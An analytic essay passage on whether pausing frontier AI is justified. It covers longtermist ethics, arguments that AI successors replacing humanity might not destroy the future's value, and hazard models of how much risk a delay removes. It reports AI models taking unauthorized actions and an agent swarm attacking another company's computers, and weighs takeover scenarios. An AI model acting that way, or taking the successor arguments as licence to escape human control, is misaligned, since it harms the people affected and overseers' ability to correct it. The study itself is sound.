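To get from the first version to the second, they argue that people ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint stands in the way, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They appeal to cases in which most people already accept something similar. Few agree with Kant that it is wrong to lie even to save a friend's life, and in wartime governments ask citizens to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives. Their principle allows some absolute limits, such as a ban on torture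 or a permanent permission to save one's own child.

The conditions are easy to meet when someone is choosing between charities or careers, which are among the main cases that Greaves and MacAskill discuss. A pause is less straightforward, because a patient whom an AI-designed treatment would have saved may die. Greaves and MacAskill argue that even if morality limits how much a society must sacrifice for the future, societies today are nowhere near the limit. That is plausible for spending on safety research, but less clear for a policy that might lead to tens of millions of deaths.

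Other philosophers dispute the principle itself. In *Staking Our Future*, Andreas Mogensen argues that there are strong grounds for rejecting the idea that constraints and personal prerogatives become insignificant whenever the stakes are high. He also uses the non-identity problem to question whether any sound argument leads from the axiological version to the deontic one. If a policy changes who will exist, the future people who would have fared better without it might never have been born, so it is hard to say whom it wrongs. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this objection would also count against climate policy, which changes who will be born too. Most of the expected damage from climate change falls on people not yet alive, but governments clearly ought to act on it.

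A different objection is that small benefits to many people may not add up to outweigh a large loss to one. Most people would save one person's life rather than spare any number of others a mild headache. On non-aggregative views, small benefits never add up in this way, and on partially aggregative views they do so only if each is comparable in size to the loss. Suppose a pause lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Each person alive gains one point of safety, while someone who dies for lack of a cure during the pause loses decades of life. On these views, that person's loss might outweigh the others' gains, however many people benefit. The philosopher Karri Heikkinen argues that both kinds of view are a problem for the deontic version, and that its defenders should argue against them rather than try to accommodate them.

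Greaves and MacAskill point to duties that seem to depend on adding up tiny benefits, such as fighting in the Second World War, voting, or reducing one's carbon emissions. They acknowledge the weakness that none of these examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people. A pause in AI development might involve this, since doctors can already name patients who will die within two years unless someone finds a treatment.

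### What democratic governments can act on

Even a convinced longtermist might not want governments to set policy on longtermist grounds. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2023) argue that the longtermist case "overshoots". It supports doing more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, but it also implies that the present generation should bear extreme costs for tiny reductions in existential risk. They conclude that democratic governments cannot use the argument to guide policy.

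Shulman and Thornley recommend that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, weighing a measure's cost against its value to people alive now. They estimate that spending about $320 billion over a decade on a package that includes up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would have killed everyone, the spending would save eight million present lives in expectation, at about $40,000 each. Governments in rich countries routinely pay far more than this to prevent a death through road safety or pollution rules. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy of this kind would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, while remaining acceptable to voters.

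This reasoning supports safety spending much more readily than a pause. If a two-year pause caused the full 124 million deaths, it would have to lower the risk of human extinction by about 1.6 percentage points to save as many present lives as it lost. A totalist using the Earth-only estimate would accept a reduction roughly a million times smaller. If a pause would reduce the risk by an amount between those two thresholds, a government's decision depends largely on which standard it uses.

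The "overshoot" objection is strongest against a government that lets the far future override everything else. A government could give future generations some weight without going that far. Shulman and Thornley allow for this by saying that governments should fund measures aimed mainly at humanity's long-term prospects if people today are willing to pay for them. People might value the survival of later generations enough to accept a pause whose costs exceeded its benefits to people now alive. But Shulman and Thornley also want longtermists to commit to the cost-benefit standard in politics, which would rule out pressing a government to impose a pause merely because of the number of people who might live in the future. The pause would have to benefit people now alive by enough to justify its cost, or those people would have to be willing to bear the difference.

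## Whether an AI takeover would destroy the future's value

The break-even formula treats a catastrophe as the loss of the whole future. That fits an asteroid that kills everyone on Earth, because nothing might ever replace humanity. But AI systems that killed everyone would still exist afterward, and they might build their own civilization and settle the galaxies that humans would otherwise have settled. The formula fits an AI takeover only if what those systems went on to create had little or no value.

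### A catastrophe of replacement

Barnett calls human extinction by AI a "catastrophe of replacement". He regards it as a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but a short-term one on a cosmic scale, because intelligence from Earth would still spread through the universe. On this view, Bostrom's astronomical numbers don't bear on the case for delay, which depends instead on how many living people AI might kill and how many it might save. Barnett expects both numbers to be large, because an AI that could wipe out humanity would need very advanced technology, and technology of that kind could also cure ageing. He also objects that technologies become safer through use and that nobody can predict effects billions of years ahead, but the replacement argument doesn't depend on these objections.

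He had set out much of this argument in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), where "unaligned" AIs are those that do not share human preferences. The essay compares three moral outlooks. A total utilitarian wants as much well-being as possible and doesn't mind whether humans or machines enjoy it. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive has to weigh the danger of AI against the medicine and wealth it could bring them. The third outlook values the survival of the human species for its own sake, and Barnett thinks it is the only one that clearly supports a long delay. He rejects it as speciesist, meaning that it discriminates by species. For example, he says its supporters would delay a cure for ageing by a century, even though billions of people would die early, to lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point.

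But a totalist would make the same trade if extinction left the universe empty, since reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of ten million years. Accepting the trade is a sign of bias towards humans only if an AI civilization would be worth about as much as a human one.

Barnett also compares AI takeover with the ordinary succession of generations, in which everyone dies and leaves the world to others whose values may be very different. As he sees it, the present generation can either be replaced by later humans or build advanced AI, which might replace it but might also let it live much longer. He doesn't think replacement by machines is obviously worse for the long-term future.

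### Who counts as humanity

Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential catastrophe allows for good successors to humans. He uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, because he sees no reason to think that the boundary of a biological species matches the boundary of what is valuable. He also suggests that permanently preventing humans from changing into something else could be an existential catastrophe.

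If AI systems replaced humans and carried on a civilization, whether this was an existential catastrophe would depend on how much value the successors achieved. It would be one if they achieved only a small part of the value that had been possible and nobody could ever put this right. Bostrom calls such an outcome a "flawed realization". In his example, machines without consciousness replace biological minds, leaving a rich and capable civilization with arguably nobody in it to benefit. Barnett is therefore right that the asteroid calculation doesn't automatically carry over to AI. But he goes too far in concluding that AI poses no astronomical risk in Bostrom's sense, because that depends on what the AI civilization would be like.

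A takeover could also be an existential catastrophe without killing everyone. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine a superintelligent AI that takes power and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps some humans alive, much as humans have conserved giant pandas.

MacAskill and Assadi also consider the view that only the end of civilization has permanent effects, because wars, dictatorships and changes in values all fade out eventually. Someone who accepted this view would try to maximize the chance that human-originating civilization survives. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this goal would not lead to work on AI alignment, because a civilization of AI systems that had killed every human would still have originated with humans. Nor would it be a reason to delay AI for the sake of alignment. They reject the view because they think people or AI systems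 could lock in particular values and institutions this century. A longtermist who wants to delay AI has to agree with them that it matters which civilization survives, and that the difference would last.

### How much a takeover would lose

Let *w* be the expected value of the future after an AI takeover, divided by the expected value of a human-led future. *w* is 0 if the takeover leaves a universe with nothing good or bad in it, 1 if the AI civilization is as good as the human-led one, and above 1 if it is better. *w* is negative if the AI future contains more bad than good.

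Suppose, for simplicity, that takeover is the only existential risk, and that *p* is the probability of avoiding it. The expected value of the future is then

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

where 1 stands for the value of the human-led future. If a delay raises the probability from *p* to *q*, the expected value goes up by

(*q* − *p*) × (1 − *w*)

The gain from a given fall in risk is therefore multiplied by 1 − *w*, so the break-even risk reduction must be divided by the same factor. The table uses the Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives and a two-year pause that leads to the loss of 144 million lives. Of these, 124 million are deaths among people alive today, and 20 million are future lives lost because the long-term future starts two years later.

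| *w* | Gain from a one-point fall in takeover risk | Break-even reduction for a two-year pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 200 trillion lives | 1 in 140 million |
| 0 | 100 trillion lives | 1 in 70 million |
| 0.5 | 50 trillion lives | 1 in 35 million |
| 0.9 | 10 trillion lives | 1 in 7 million |

A totalist who expects an AI civilization to be 90% as good as a human one needs ten times the reduction in risk that the asteroid calculation requires, which is still tiny. The required reduction becomes large only when *w* is extremely close to 1. If *w* is exactly 1, the only benefit of preventing a takeover is saving the eight billion people alive at the time, and the two-year pause has to lower the risk by about 1.8 percentage points to make up for the 144 million lives lost to the delay.

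Barnett would refuse a ten-year delay that cut extinction risk by one percentage point. For a totalist using the Earth-only estimate, he is right only if *w* is above about 0.99999. David Denkenberger made the same objection in a reply to Barnett's 2026 essay, arguing that the stakes stay astronomical unless the two futures differ in value by less than one part in a billion. The larger the future could be, the closer in value the two must be for Barnett's refusal to be right.

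Because *w* is an expected value, even small doubts about AI successors lower it. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that an AI civilization would match a human one, and a 10% chance that it would be worthless, should use 0.9. Some AI catastrophes might also leave no AI civilization. Toby Tremlett, another reader of the 2026 essay, mentions that people might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems can maintain themselves. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI systems would stop too. If a tenth of the extinction risk from AI were of this kind, *w* averaged over all AI-caused extinctions would be 0.9, even if every surviving AI civilization were as good as a human one.

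If *w* is above 1, lowering the risk of takeover makes the expected future worse, and a delay that entrenched human values would do great harm. Barnett's argument requires *w* to be at least very close to 1, while his critics' argument only requires it to be noticeably lower than 1.

### Would the successors be conscious?

If well-being requires consciousness, a civilization of unconscious machines would have none. Bostrom has called this possibility "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks the worry is confused because it assumes, without justification, that biological tissue produces something of moral value that computers can't replicate. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a collection of short posts, he says that various physicalist views, which hold that consciousness is a physical phenomenon, should lead people to expect AIs to be conscious whether or not they share human preferences.

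Barnett's main evidence comes from evolution. Many people think octopuses are conscious, but their last common ancestor with humans was a very simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If both are conscious, consciousness probably arose more than once, in very different nervous systems. He also appeals to global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when a mind makes it available to many of its processes at once. A computer could be organized this way.

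A reader of the 2024 essay explained why this might not persuade those who expect the worst. They tend to think of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and of consciousness, joy and friendship as separate features that humans happen to have. On this view, an AI could be far better than humans at achieving goals without having any of those features. The octopus is weak evidence against this view because, like humans, it is an animal with a body to protect and a nervous system that evolved to protect it. It suggests that consciousness isn't limited to vertebrates, but is much weaker evidence about software.

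There are also many possibilities between no experience and a population of minds like ours. In a 2026 reply to Barnett, Dylan Richardson guessed that there is a 50% chance that AI systems have only brief mental states that end when a task does. An AI civilization might also be one enormous mind instead of trillions of separate ones. It isn't clear how a totalist should compare either case with a large human population.

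But *w* need not be zero even if the AI systems in charge were not conscious, because, as Greaves observed, they could still create other beings with good lives. A human-led future might also rely on AI for nearly all its work. Barnett argues that in either future, whether the AI workers are conscious will depend mostly on whether conscious ones are cheaper to run. If that is right, the consciousness of AI workers gives little reason to prefer human control, and the comparison depends on what those in charge choose to create.

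### What the successors would want

AI systems might be conscious and still have goals that produce little of value. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Barnett quotes, thinks people compare AI systems with children too readily. He finds it just as realistic to compare them with companies and to imagine an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit.

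Barnett replies that achieving a strange goal can still make its owner happy. Someone who longs for an expensive watch gets satisfaction from owning one, and an AI might get the same satisfaction from making paperclips. He also doubts that the goals would be so strange, since developers train AI systems largely on human writing, from which the systems learn human ideas about what is worth having. And human values are themselves not very utilitarian. Few people are total utilitarians. People bring vast numbers of animals into existence mainly to eat them, and most would rather preserve wild habitats than replace them with datacentres full of happy minds. Barnett concludes that AI systems could easily turn out to be more utilitarian than humans.

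The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed with Barnett about where the future's value would come from. Greenblatt expects nearly all of it to come from deliberate efforts to create good lives, because the same computing power can produce far more well-being when used for that purpose than when well-being is a by-product of economic activity. On this view, it matters little that most people are selfish. If humans would spend a tenth of their resources on creating good lives and an AI civilization would spend a hundredth of its resources just as efficiently, *w* is about 0.1. If the AI civilization would spend a fifth, *w* is about 2.

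Barnett objected that an AI that selfishly makes itself happy adds as much well-being as one that an altruist creates to be happy. Greenblatt agreed that selfish happiness counts but thought there would be much less of it, since selfish beings have little reason to create more beings. Barnett replied that if alignment leads to a small population of very rich humans, a much larger population of poorer AI systems might contain more well-being. Neither had evidence about how many AI systems there would be or what they would want.

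Moral reflection is another reason to expect more from humans. Greenblatt thinks that people who reflect carefully on morality would come to agree substantially, and that AI systems would agree with them less because training may leave those systems with distorted and oddly specific values. Richardson compares human moral progress to sand that eventually reaches the bottom of an hourglass, because people keep changing along with their culture and technology. AI systems might never follow the same path. MacAskill and Assadi give a reason to doubt this hopeful view of human history, which is that people with power may learn what is good and not care. That would lower the value of a human-led future, but it would raise *w* only if AI systems were less likely to fail in the same way.

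The good behavior of today's chatbots is some evidence that an AI takeover would not destroy the future's value. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that future systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty, he writes, whereas developers can choose training data that discourages both. But chatbots' behavior is a poor guide to *w*, because *w* depends on the systems that would seize power, and a system that overthrows humanity has done something most people would regard as monstrous. Davidson accepts that the comparison looks much worse for AI when limited to cases where a takeover has happened.

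### Futures worse than nothing

A takeover could also lead to suffering on a very large scale. Pain seems to have evolved because it controls behaviour effectively. An AI that needed billions of worker systems might make them feel something similar if that improved their work, and it would have no reason to stop if it didn't care about suffering. A reader of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* thought that very intelligent workers might not need pain, since they could foresee danger without it, but that fear and stress might still be useful to them. The same could happen under human control, as factory farming shows. *w* would be negative only if the AI civilization contained more suffering than happiness while the human-led future remained good on balance.

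*w* could also be negative if an expanding AI with no conscious experience took galaxies that other civilizations would eventually have filled. That outcome would be worse than if an asteroid had wiped out humanity.

When *w* is −0.5, preventing a takeover is worth one and a half times as much as when *w* is 0. This changes the break-even point very little, but it matters more when a policy lowers the risk of one catastrophe and raises the risk of another. For example, a pause that lowered the risk of a takeover with *w* = −0.5 by one percentage point, but raised the risk of an extinction that left nothing behind by 1.2 points, would still increase the future's expected value.

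### What follows from not knowing

Barnett is unsure whether AI successors would be as good as humans. He sees considerations on both sides and concludes that alignment is "plausibly approximately neutral" for a total utilitarian. If an AI civilization is equally likely to be worthless or twice as good as a human one, then *w* is 1 on average, and a total utilitarian has no reason to prefer human control.

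The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied with a simple model in which ignorance about AI values does not have this effect. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values that use human moral concepts, and humans hold a thousand of them, including utilitarianism. An AI aligned with humanity as a whole gives each of the thousand equal weight, so utilitarianism gets 1/1,000. If an unaligned AI holds a random thousand of the million, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that utilitarianism is among them, and it would then get 1/1,000 of the weight. Utilitarianism's expected weight is therefore one in a million, a thousandth of its weight under the aligned AI.

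If the value of each future is proportional to the weight that utilitarianism gets, *w* is 0.001. The model treats the AI's values as a random draw, which Barnett would dispute because of how developers train these systems. But even with a 50% chance that an AI had picked up its values from humans, *w* would be only about 0.5. The model also assumes that the other sets of values produce nothing a utilitarian would want, and *w* would be higher if they did. *w* would be close to 1 only if AI systems were about as likely as humans to pursue what is good, or were likely to create it by accident.

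Barnett replied by returning to the comparison with human generations. He argued that nobody knows what future people will value, and that utilitarianism barely existed as a movement 500 years ago, so someone who worries about unaligned AI should worry almost as much about their own descendants. Shah accepted that he would be troubled if later generations came to glorify war and slavery. But he expected to have much more in common with future humans than with an unaligned AI, since he shares far more of his background with them. Shah's answer seems better, because even though values change between human generations, each generation grows up among people who hold the old ones.

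Uncertainty about *w* can be a reason for caution. A reader posting as calebp pointed out that if AI systems turn out to be worthy successors, humans can hand the future to them later, whereas humans who have lost control can't expect to get it back. Suppose again that an AI civilization is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. Humans who stayed in control, found out which it was and handed over only in the good case would achieve an average of 1.5, compared with 1 if they committed to either future without finding out. Bostrom similarly argued in 2013 that people who are unsure of their ultimate aims should preserve their ability to recognize what is valuable and steer towards it.

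Barnett answers that this reasoning favours human values from the start. The reasoning also depends on the humans in charge investigating the question honestly and acting on the answer. If they would never give up control, the average falls back to 1 and the advantage disappears. With stakes this high, even a small chance that they would give it up is very valuable, provided the delay doesn't otherwise make a good handover less likely.

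Barnett's remaining answer, from his exchange with Denkenberger, is that even if a human-led future would be better, preventing a takeover now may only postpone the day when humans lose control. Prevention would then gain a few more years or centuries of human rule on Earth, which is negligible on an astronomical scale. Denkenberger also thinks that humans will probably lose control eventually, but he points out that Barnett's conclusion requires this to be practically certain. If there is a 99% chance that humans will lose control later anyway, the gain from preventing a takeover now is a hundredth of what it would otherwise be. A two-year pause would then have to lower the risk by about 1 in 700,000 if *w* is 0, and by about 1 in 70,000 if *w* is 0.9.

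## Estimating how much risk a delay removes

For a totalist, nearly any real reduction in risk justifies a two-year pause, unless an AI takeover would barely reduce the value of the future. The totalist's main question is therefore whether delay lowers the risk at all. A government that counts only people alive now would need a reduction of about 1.6 percentage points, so it also has to ask how much delay lowers the risk.

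Nobody has measured how quickly safety work makes advanced AI less dangerous. The available estimates come from models and forecasters' judgments, but the models show what a delay has to achieve to help.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

A hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a whole period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of a catastrophe during that period is

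1 − e^(−*H*)

When *H* is small, it nearly equals the probability. For example, a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* divides this danger into two kinds. State hazard builds up with time spent at a capability level, because an AI system in use might act against its developers' intentions and has more opportunities to do so the longer it runs. Step hazard builds up with each advance to a higher level, because nobody yet knows how the new system will behave. In the simplest version, step hazard depends on how far capability advances, not how fast.

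Suppose developers take ten months to get from current systems to much stronger ones. If state hazard is 0.002 a month and the advance carries a step hazard of 0.1, *H* is 0.12 and the risk is 11.3%. If they take 20 months instead, total state hazard doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, step hazard stays at 0.1, and the risk rises to 13.1%.

Now suppose that they pause for ten months at the start and then advance at the original speed, and that researchers use the pause to find methods that halve every later hazard. The pause adds 0.02 to *H*, and the contribution from the rest of the path falls from 0.12 to 0.06, so *H* is 0.08 and the risk is 7.7%. The research would have to remove a sixth of the later hazard to offset the 0.02 added by the pause.

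### Why slower progress can be more dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the same distinction to argue that faster technological progress often makes civilization safer. They begin with the case in which all the hazard is state hazard. Cumulative hazard is then the hazard rate at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, summed across levels. Moving through a dangerous range of technology twice as fast halves the cumulative hazard from that range, even if the hazard rate is higher for a while.

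Permanent stagnation eventually ends in catastrophe in this model, because even a small constant hazard drives the chance of survival toward zero over time. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving for 1,000 years is 37%, and the chance of surviving for 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000. Growth can also lower risk, because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically positive and may be high.

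They call step hazard "transition risk" and allow it to depend on speed. If the monthly danger is proportional to the speed of progress, going twice as fast doubles the danger per month and halves the number of months, so the total stays the same. If the monthly danger grows with the square of the speed, going twice as fast doubles the total. Slowing down then reduces it, but a complete stop is still not the safest choice in the long run. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

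One of their examples supports delay because it assumes that protective policy improves with time, regardless of how advanced technology is. The hazard at time *t* is the level of technology multiplied by (1 + *t*)^(−2). If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, which leaves a 13.5% chance of surviving forever. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. AI resembles this example to the extent that researchers and lawmakers need a certain amount of time regardless of what the models can do, but not if safety research requires better models.

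A pause in frontier AI also differs from the slowdowns these results mainly concern. The 2024 draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper is about "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up dangerous and protective technologies alike. A pause would hold back one technology while safety research on it continued. Their work gives good reason to doubt that slower is automatically safer, but it does not show that such a pause would fail.

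### Gan's model

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), applies the distinction directly to AI. In Gan's model, a leading lab normally devotes 45% of its computing power, or compute, to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. The lab's total compute doubles every six months, and capability research speeds up as models improve because the lab uses its own models to do the research.

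The model covers the period from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from one to the other. Progress is slow at first, and the lab covers the upper half of this capability range in the last three months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that reduces both kinds of hazard by the same factor:

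hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−*S*)

Step hazard here is the danger per unit of capability gained. Each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves it, and what researchers learn from early models also reduces the hazard from later ones. Each month of safety research at its usual 5% of the lab's compute removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Extra compute has sharply diminishing returns, so giving safety research all of the lab's compute, 20 times the usual amount, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

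At full speed, the probability of an irreversible loss of human control is 75%. Gan compares this with a policy called learn-then-replay. The lab spends a year with all its compute on safety research, and then follows its original development path exactly 12 months late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can match its old pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. This policy reduces the risk to 2%, or to 8% if safety research is only 69% as productive as the scenario assumes.

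Under this plan, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of services. Another version has 7.5 months of learning and then keeps 39% of compute for customers. It reduces their loss to 4.1% and leaves a risk of 8% at the assumed productivity.

Gan also calculates how soon a lab could meet a fixed safety limit, set at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the limit, so the lab would have to halve it 5.84 times. With all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.94 months, so no plan can meet the limit in less than 17.2 months. Gan allows 30 months in all, the original 18 plus a year's lead over the nearest rival. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can meet the limit by that deadline.

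The inputs are forecasters' judgments, as Gan states. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In the same example, the group judged that a regime of outside assessors and capped risk would cut the danger to about 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause produces the 40%. The model therefore isn't evidence that a year of safety work would greatly reduce the risk, because that belief is one of its inputs.

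### Changing the inputs

Other forecasters expect much less danger. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers that found median estimates of 5% to 10%. The table shows the results of Gan's formula for a simple 12-month pause with these lower starting risks and less productive safety research. During the pause, which comes at the start of the period, the lab moves its capability compute into safety research. Development then resumes at its old pace, with the usual 5% for safety.

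| Risk without a pause | Safety research as productive as assumed | Half as productive | A tenth as productive | No effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 15% | 38% | 68% | 76% |
| 25% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 21% | 25.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 3.5% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 5.1% |

A one-year delay could lead to the deaths of at most 62 million people, or about 0.8% of those alive today. If safety research is at least a tenth as productive as assumed, every reduction in risk in the table is more than 0.8 percentage points, although the fall from 5% to 4.1% is only slightly more. If the research has no effect, the delay makes things slightly worse.

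These results look robust, but they assume that the first model in the period is fairly safe. Its state hazard is only 0.00235 a month, so waiting adds very little risk. They also assume that the lab obeys the rule, and they leave out any danger after the period ends. If safety knowledge gained on one generation of models were useless for the next, the pause would belong in the last column no matter how much researchers had learned.

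### Why an early month is worth more

Gan measures the value of a month's pause by the cumulative hazard that it saves:

value = *m* × *A* − *w*

Here *m* is the rate at which research reduces later hazard, *A* is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard during a pause. At the start of the full-speed path, *A* is 1.386. With safety research at its usual share, *m* is 0.086 and a one-month pause lowers cumulative hazard by 0.117. Because *w* is small at this point, a pause would lower the risk even if *m* were only 0.0017, a fiftieth of the assumed value.

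The value of a month falls from then on and becomes negative just before month 16. By that point, continuing to run the current model is dangerous, and there is less danger left for new knowledge to prevent. Three quarters of the total danger comes in the last three months, so a lab that waits for clear signs of trouble might pause too late.

This seems to conflict with Bostrom's advice to pause late, when researchers can study the real system. Gan tests a version of that idea by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the period. The best time to pause is still the beginning, unless half of what researchers learn early on also becomes obsolete. With both changes, the best time to start is month 9.2, and a 12-month pause starting then leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for one that starts at once. A larger jump in productivity near the end would favour Bostrom's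 timing more strongly.

"Early" here means early in a period that begins when AI can already automate software engineering, not as early as possible. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, so he now expects extra time to be useful.

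### Compute overhang

If chip factories keep producing during a pause in AI training, developers will have more compute when they resume and could advance much faster than before. The unused capacity is called a compute overhang. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause can backfire, and the AI Futures Project warns that compute left idle under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

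In Gan's scenario, a lab that pauses for 12 months at the start and then resumes with its usual share of compute reaches the final milestone only 5.2 months late. This can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything during the pause. The pause adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because the first model is fairly safe, but moving faster through the later, more dangerous levels subtracts 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A permanent cap on capability research raises the risk when safety research is useless, because the lab spends longer at the dangerous levels. A cap that stretches the schedule from 18 months to 30 raises it by 5.4 points.

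The benefit of catching up disappears if the pause starts after month 12.8, when the model the lab has stopped improving is already too dangerous. The benefit also depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If hazard rises more steeply, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example where it grows with the square of speed, catching up could make the pause increase risk overall. That seems the more realistic worry, since developers in a hurry have less time to test each model before they train the next.

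Learn-then-replay avoids the problem by holding the lab to its old pace afterwards. A regulator would therefore have to keep limiting capability research after the pause ended, for 18 months in Gan's scenario. Gan also assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are. If a long pause discouraged companies from buying chips, the overhang would be smaller.

### How little time some delays gain

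In late 2026, Anthropic delayed only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

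The AI Futures Project expects this to postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, only about 6% of the six weeks. The rest of Anthropic's research and development continued, so most progress did not have to wait for the new model.

Lifland expects more from another measure Anthropic is trying, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for AI research. He estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

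Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results from the same group's model. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The delay is longer than 60 days because the lab has to wait again with each new model, but it is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. On these estimates, Amodei's proposed wait would gain about four months, well short of the "year or two" that he says could greatly reduce the risk.

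A delay can reduce risk through the safety work done during it, as well as by postponing later models. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic paused some of its training after its Claude models took unauthorized actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company used the time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes meant to contain its models. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These measures could reduce the danger from later models even if the pause doesn't postpone them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdown was a good first step, but that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls and needed to use the extra time to build them.

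### Learning from research or from use

Barnett doubts that even a pause lasting years would make AI much safer. He points out that planes, cars, lifts, electrical systems and anaesthesia became safer because people used them on a large scale, found out what went wrong and fixed it in the next version. Abstract thinking about dangers and narrow laboratory experiments achieved much less. Barnett believes that AI is following the same pattern, since language models have become better at doing what users want and keeping to safety guidelines, and that a halt would mostly interrupt this process. He also considers the risk of extinction from AI very low even without a pause.

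A pause in training stronger models would not stop people from using the existing ones, however, and developers could keep learning from their mistakes. Gan allows for this by assuming that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute. In the scenario, even a pause in which all compute serves customers lowers the risk if it starts before about month 15. Barnett's argument is stronger if a new generation's problems appear only when people use it, because two more years with current models would then teach developers little about those problems.

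In Barnett's historical examples, people also survived the failures and could correct them. Engineers can examine the wreckage of a plane crash and change the design, but if an AI system took permanent control, nobody could release a safer version. Learning from use can prevent such a disaster only if smaller failures give enough warning and developers have time to act on them. A reader of Barnett's, posting as titotal, agreed that society adapts to a technology as it spreads, but thought this was harder when change is very quick. The process of adaptation that Barnett describes can therefore support a slower pace, though not a complete halt.

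The OpenAI agents' attack on another company's computers in 2026 partly supports both sides. It did little damage, and the industry learned from it, much as Barnett would predict. However, Barnett had also written in January of that year that models seemed genuinely ethical in the vast majority of interactions with users, and the attack showed that good behaviour in ordinary conversations is a poor guide to what large groups of agents will do. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe, and he worries that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

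Amodei and the AI Futures Project both expect extra time to help, but they differ on how much is necessary. Lifland, who wants many years, does not think researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if they use AI to speed up the work. A short delay could still reduce the risk substantially. In his group's worked example, the safety regime removes almost half the danger but leaves a 40% chance of catastrophe.

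### Dangers that continue during a delay

A pause in AI does not prevent nuclear wars or pandemics, and it might postpone tools for preventing them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) mentions that AI that is both safe and powerful is desirable partly because it could automate a wide range of measures against other catastrophes. If such AI would bring these other risks close to zero, every year of delay adds a year of exposure to them.

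If other existential risks amount to 0.1% a year, a one-year pause has to lower the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points just to leave total existential risk unchanged, and a two-year pause by about 0.2. The one-year pause in the table lowers AI risk by 0.9 points even if the starting risk is 5% and safety research is a tenth as productive as Gan assumes. For a totalist, though, counting these other risks raises the reduction that a two-year pause must achieve from 1 in 70 million to about 1 in 500.

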